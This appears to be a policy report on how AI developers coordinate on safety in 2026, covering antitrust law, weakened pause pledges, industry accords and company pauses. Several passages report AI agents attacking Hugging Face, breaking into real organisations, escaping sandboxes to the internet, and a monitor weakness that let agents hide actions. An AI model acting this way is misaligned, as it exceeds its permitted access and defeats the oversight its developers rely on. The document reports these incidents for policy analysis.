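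On 18 September 2026, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when rival leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The subscribers also see the July employee statement as an early part of the coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

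The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, and praising an essay is not obviously a promise to do what it recommends. The flagship models released in November also make a pact to slow down less plausible. But the case shows that developers can face an expensive lawsuit even if the government has no interest in bringing one.

### Ways to get certainty

Companies that want more certainty about what competition law allows can use several existing routes or ask for new ones. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the debate over a waiver.

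| Route | Protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity | The agencies consider properly designed sharing of technical threat information unlikely to raise concerns | Agreements on capabilities, release dates or pace, and private suits |
| Business-review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to sue over a particular plan | A later change of mind, and suits by anyone else |
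| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts must use the rule of reason, and notified ventures can avoid triple damages | Limits on what members sell, and suits for actual losses |
| New guidance | The agencies explain how they would treat AI safety work | Private suits, and withdrawal by a later administration |
| Statutory exemption | The activities it covers do not break antitrust law | Anything outside its wording |

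In their 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the FTC distinguish technical information, such as the signs of an attack, from information about prices, costs, customers or business plans. Most jailbreak warnings are similar enough to technical information that the same reasoning applies. Judges do not have to follow an agency's statement, but Mondaq notes that courts may find one persuasive.

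Companies ask for a business-review letter by describing their plan to the Justice Department. The department can answer that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided the procedure because they fear the last answer, which would leave them as uncertain as before, with the department now aware of their plan.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research ventures and standards bodies. If they notify the government, plaintiffs can recover at most their actual losses, so the subscribers in the earlier example could recover $120 million instead of $360 million. A venture that wins in court may also recover its legal fees. Developers could probably use the act for joint tests and shared benchmarks, but it does not cover agreements that restrict how members market or supply their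 products, or most exchanges of commercial information. Holland & Knight considers the act's protection for pacing only partial.

An agency cannot create a statutory exemption by issuing guidance. Congress created one for cybersecurity in a 2015 act that lets companies exchange threat information and help one another respond to threats. Felstead thinks the act's wording may already cover some AI safety research, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

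### The 2025 proposals

Felstead accepts that courts would probably allow most safety cooperation, but argues that companies may avoid it because nobody has told them it is allowed. His most ambitious proposal is to amend the 1993 research act to allow pauses that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk. Developers would have to agree on these pauses through a transparent and reviewable process, and the pauses would need a time limit and specific triggers, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

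The limits partly address the worry that companies would use safety as cover for a cartel. But the amendment might not achieve much if it only had courts judge pauses under the rule of reason instead of condemning them outright. Under the act, courts must consider factors that affect competition, and the engineers' case suggests that they could not count lives saved among them. Congress would have to specify that safety counts, or exempt qualifying pauses altogether.

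He also proposes an exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity act. The Law Reform Institute's draft bill, which he supports, would cover "information or assistance" exchanged to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model. The draft would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow.

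That safeguard matters because "assistance" with "mitigating" a risk could be read broadly. A developer might claim that it was assisting a rival by agreeing to delay its own model. Under the draft, the government could still intervene, but customers who lost money could not recover it. The proposal is therefore fairly convincing for vulnerabilities and incident reports, provided the final wording clearly excludes agreements on output.

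For a quicker remedy, Felstead wants the agencies to replace the general guidelines on competitor collaborations that they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. With five American frontier developers, this zone would cover joint research by two of them but not by three, which would leave only two independent efforts. A group of three might qualify if the agencies also counted Chinese developers. To cover an industry-wide warning system, new guidelines would need a zone defined by what companies share rather than by how many take part.

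Agencies can also easily withdraw such protection, as they did with the old guidelines. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against that withdrawal, so his suspicion of an exemption may not extend to guidance.

Felstead's last proposal is for the Justice Department to invite developers to request business reviews. This would require no new law, and the department would examine an actual agreement instead of guessing what companies might do. Experts the Chamber consulted liked the idea, though one stressed that replies would have to be prompt and another doubted that today's agencies would handle reviews well. A six-month review would be useful for a standing information channel but too slow for a developer that had just found a dangerous capability.

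The 2025 paper leaves another possibility, the Defense Production Act, for later research. The Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. It might suit an emergency pause, but only if the president wanted one. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" in September, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

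### What happened in 2026

Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Google supported the bill, and a statement from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) quotes a Google executive who said it would give the industry "clear rules of the road". Claims Journal describes it as a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work.

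A House proposal went further. In June, Representative Bob Latta had offered an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same title as the Law Reform Institute's draft. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* shows that it would have protected exchanges of security information and exchanges meant to coordinate delays that reduce security risks. Protecting coordination on delays would have changed the law on pacing, while protecting exchanges of security information would mostly have confirmed what companies can probably do already.

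Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Claims Journal also cited a source who said that the Schiff–Banks bill had gone into the defence bill, but called the odds of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year slim. There is no sign that an exemption had become law by early December.

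Chris Lehane said on 15 September that OpenAI needed no waiver. He said its talks with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks and compared them to cooperation on safety among airlines. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible, because companies can discuss safety under existing law and still need an exemption to agree to slow down.

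The broader request made critics suspicious of the narrower one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's campaign for an exemption "a ruse". PYMNTS reported in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that lawmakers had also questioned whether a waiver would entrench the largest companies.

The Justice Department was more open to cooperation than to an exemption. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general then running its Antitrust Division, suggested in September that existing law left enough room for safety work. According to Mondaq, he cited the 2014 cybersecurity statement and said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Bloomberg reported that the department was considering guidance on AI safety.

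The department does not appear to have issued any guidance by early December, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for it in mid-November. Woodward may not be the one to decide, since Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Meetings would help companies explain their plans but would protect them less than a letter they can show to a judge.

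### Prohibition or uncertainty

Legal uncertainty can deter companies from lawful cooperation. Suppose sharing a finding is worth $2 million to a company, but its lawyers see a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $150 million in fees, disruption and settlement. The expected cost is $3 million, so the company doesn't share the finding. Guidance that reduced that chance to 1% would cut the expected cost to $1.5 million and make sharing worthwhile.

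Despite legal uncertainty, developers have tested each other's models, set up a confidential channel for warnings and used it against companies that copy their models. If they still share little about unreleased capabilities, commercial rivalry is probably a bigger reason than antitrust law. A company that blames the law could test that explanation by requesting a business review.

Competition law mainly creates uncertainty for developers that share information about vulnerabilities, run joint tests or set open standards, and quick guidance from the agencies would remove much of that uncertainty. Agreements on minimum safeguards are a closer case, and their legality depends more on their details than on their purpose. Guidance cannot remove the legal obstacle to agreements to delay training or release, because the agencies cannot prevent private suits or require judges to count safety as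 a competitive benefit. Developers that want to slow down together need Congress to exempt their agreement or require the delay.

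## Whether voluntary cooperation lasts when it is costly

Most of developers' safety promises need no antitrust exemption, because each company makes them individually. Such a promise is easy to sign and becomes hard to keep only when it requires a company to stop work that a rival continues.

### What the Seoul commitments produced

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories include all five American frontier developers, along with firms such as Microsoft, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would test its models for severe risks and what it would do about them.

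METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies as of that December, ten months after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one.

Most of the policies work in a similar way. The company names some dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models against the thresholds and adds protections as a model approaches one. If the protections aren't ready, the company holds the model back. But not every policy has all these parts, as METR found:

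| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Some internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A way to update the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full capability | 7 |

All twelve companies kept a way to change their policy, but only eight described when they would stop developing a model. The count also includes vague policies. xAI is credited with having thresholds, although its document covers thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Meta used much firmer wording, and said it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

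California has since made part of this compulsory. Under Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer still decides what the framework contains, and the risk of a penalty gives it a reason to commit to less.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first policy of this kind. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on publishing roadmaps for the company's safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

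Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing its development. A better argument for the change, like the earlier one about China, is that if only the careful developer stops, a careless one will soon release a similar model. The careful company would also lose customers, and with them some of the money it spends on safety research. A pause by a company with almost no lead may therefore achieve very little.

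If several companies adopt the same condition, all of them may be free to continue. Suppose A and B each promise to pause an unsafe model, provided they are at least three months ahead. If A leads by two months, neither has to pause, even if both models are unsafe, because A's lead is too small and B has none. When three companies release flagship models within ten days of one another, as they did in November 2026, such a promise would rarely apply to any of them. In the race model described earlier, the leader also cuts safety most when its lead is small.

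A promise to pause would work better if it depended on what rivals do rather than on how far behind they are. If two companies each promise to pause when the other does, and can check, a joint pause is at least possible. But if each waits for the other to go first, neither will pause, so someone else has to set the date or decide that a danger has appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found this gap in the calls for a pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed by the summer. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would judge.

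The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had asked a panel of experts to grade AI companies. The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". The panel recommended that Anthropic reverse its change, partly to restore the credibility of its other commitments.

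METR counted all four companies among the eight with conditions for halting development, and xAI had no such conditions. So by July 2026, every American frontier developer had either weakened its promise to stop unilaterally or had none. Some of the weakening may have come before METR's count, since OpenAI and Google had already revised their policies when METR made it.

### How an outside panel rated the companies

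For the index, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They used 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

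| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

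The last column covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including a company's strategy, its research and its monitoring of models used internally. Even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+ there. The panel also found it often unclear who inside a company could stop a model. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind the reviewers could not tell which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

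The index is more useful for rough groupings than for exact ranks. The institute cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and a secretive company may score no better than a careless one. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and not all of them graded every domain, so the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful. Some indicators also reflect the institute's priorities. One records whether a company answered its survey, and another records whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

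The grades also don't predict accidents very well. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because of its broad testing and its work with outside testers. But less than six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests.

### When companies stopped anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the months after that attack, although neither had an agreement with a rival to do so.

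OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning aimed at new products for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety work. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with limits on the model's help with cyberattacks.

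This pause is the best evidence that a published policy can affect what a company does. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI paused before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. But it might have paused after the Hugging Face attack even without a policy, and it alone decided when the new safeguards were good enough.

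Anthropic took a narrower step. In July, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it described halting outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's settings. The company fixed the problems the agents found, cut the environments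 off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October.

The public learned of the restart three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had published findings the day before from a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. A rival deciding whether to match OpenAI's caution would have had to rely solely on OpenAI's account of when the pause ended and what it had achieved.

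In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the poor alignment results described earlier. It never released that version, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

In the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, no company would have done any of this alone. But the delays were short. Eleven days is about a seventh of the eleven weeks between the launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout. Carrying on would also have been expensive, because another break-in could have led to lawsuits and investigations, and businesses have little use for an agent that ignores its limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will stop to fix something that has already gone wrong. It is much less certain that either would stop for six months over a danger that has not yet caused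 an incident.

### A standards authority on the model of FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could take over some of these decisions from the individual companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in July 2026, calling for the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. According to The Straits Times, he said the funding should "likely mostly come from industry" because the testers would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power.

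Hassabis's model was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he wanted the government to back the AI version, which could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation.

The companies lost that backing when the White House's draft executive order stalled. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no confirmed launch by early December.

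*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and turn the three companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden.

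Nobody has explained how the authority would enforce its standards, and the comparison with FINRA is weakest on this point. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. A government agency also supervises FINRA. An AI developer that disliked a ruling from a purely private body could resign from it and keep selling the same model.

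The authority's membership is also in dispute. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who objects to incumbents writing the rules, has accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel". If Meta stays out, the three founders will together face the same problem as a single company that takes precautions alone.

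### The White House accord

Meta did sign the agreement the White House arranged five days after The Information's report. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories as President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). All five American frontier developers therefore accepted the same text, which is rare.

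The text fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls:

- Each company monitors its models in training and in use, for instance for help with biological or chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
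- A committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

This is close to what Zuckerberg wanted, because each company remains responsible for its own technology. The signatories agreed to meet and develop standards, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but not on what those standards would require. So many companies probably signed because the accord committed them to little that they were not already doing. WBOI points out that they had already taken or promised some of the steps.

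Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its signatories left open whether to turn it into law later. They had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies. CNA (2026) reports that by the end of the year each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls into practice. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, which is softer wording than for the other steps.

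In July 2023 the Biden administration began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies on security testing, sharing information and labelling AI-generated content. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The companies had made more progress on security testing and watermarks than on publicly reporting what their systems could do. It was never clear how much of this progress they would have made without the commitments.

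A company that declines to comment may still be keeping its promise, but it has less reason to keep a promise made to one president once another takes office. The accord has the same weakness, because Trump's administration set its milestones and would have to notice if a company missed one. His new "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials, is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, but neither task amounts to inspecting companies.

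### The Paris call

In Paris on 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Four civil-society organisations also signed, as did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

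Global News also names Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the list that the Canadian prime minister's office released. Britain and the United States are not on it either, although Britain and Japan took part in the meeting and the US Treasury secretary attended. China, Google and Meta did not sign, and xAI is not on the list, which leaves only two of the five American frontier developers. Several of the ten companies on the list make images or video and do not compete at the frontier of language models.

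The duties are more specific than those in the White House accord. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets them out:

- Developers will publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build ways to shut them down.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
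- Developers, governments and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating models and publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format, in one public repository.
- All of them will strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, such as cyberattacks and losses of control.

The repository could be the most useful part. Each company reports its test results in its own way, so readers can seldom compare two models. A standard format would make comparison easier and missing results easy to see.

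But the signatories are not legally bound to do any of this. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which would at least bring the United States and China into the discussion.

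### What makes a promise hold

A company has a financial reason to keep a promise if the expected penalty for breaking it is larger than the cost of keeping it. Suppose a month's delay would cost Anthropic 5% of a month's sales. At its expected 2026 sales of $53 billion, that is about $220 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation would make almost no difference. If outsiders had a 50% chance of noticing a breach, the penalty would have to exceed $440 million before breaking the promise would lose money on average. With a 90% chance, about $245 million would be enough. Better verification can therefore reduce the penalty needed, which is a strong argument for embedded evaluators.

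Customers, staff and investors can impose some of the penalty, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it may be small. The company weakened its best-known safety promise in February. Investors may have cared about the change, but they still valued the company at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November.

The arrangements of 2024 to 2026 differ on each of the features that might make a company keep its word:

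| | Who can check | Deadline | Cost of a breach | American frontier developers (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Anyone can see whether a policy exists | February 2025 | Criticism, and fines in California | 5 |
| Anthropic's pause condition | Mostly Anthropic, which judges its own lead | None | Criticism | 1 |
| White House accord | An auditor that each company hires | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None specified | 5 |
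| Paris call | Independent experts and readers of a public repository | None | None specified | 2 |
| Planned standards authority | Auditors that it certifies | None for companies yet | Not settled | 3 |

Among the promises whose outcome is known, whether a company kept its promise seems to depend mostly on how hard it was to keep and whether outsiders could check it. Twelve companies kept the promise to publish a policy, which was easy to do and which anyone could check. Four of the largest weakened their promises to pause, which were harder to keep and depended on their own judgement. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team was expensive to keep and so vague that nobody outside the company could prove a breach.

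Deadlines help only if someone monitors compliance. Eight signatories missed the Seoul deadline without any obvious penalty. Deadlines are more useful for a document or an appointment than for a pause, because nobody knows when a dangerous capability will appear. The equivalent for a pause is a trigger that the company cannot reinterpret once it is met, such as a failed test run by an outside evaluator.

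Wide membership removes the excuse that a rival is still racing, but every extra member is another company that might cheat. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of keeping a promise, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 59%. Adding members can also weaken the terms, as the White House accord suggests. A demanding promise among three companies may do more good than an easy one among six, provided the three can tolerate competition from companies outside the agreement.

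Companies can also escape a promise by rewriting it, as Anthropic did. A notice period would make this harder. If a change to a safety policy took effect only after six months, a company could not drop its pledge to pause in the week the pledge first applied. Rivals would have time to respond, and evaluators could report what the change allowed. None of the five arrangements in the table seems to include a notice period.

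A law could set the trigger, notice period and penalty for every developer at once. In November Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act that would create a national minimum for AI rules and, as Hashim and colleagues report, treat AI that improves itself as a category of catastrophic risk. Congress has not passed it. The next deadline that anyone can check companies against is 31 December 2026, when the six signatories of the White House accord are due to announce how they will control their models.
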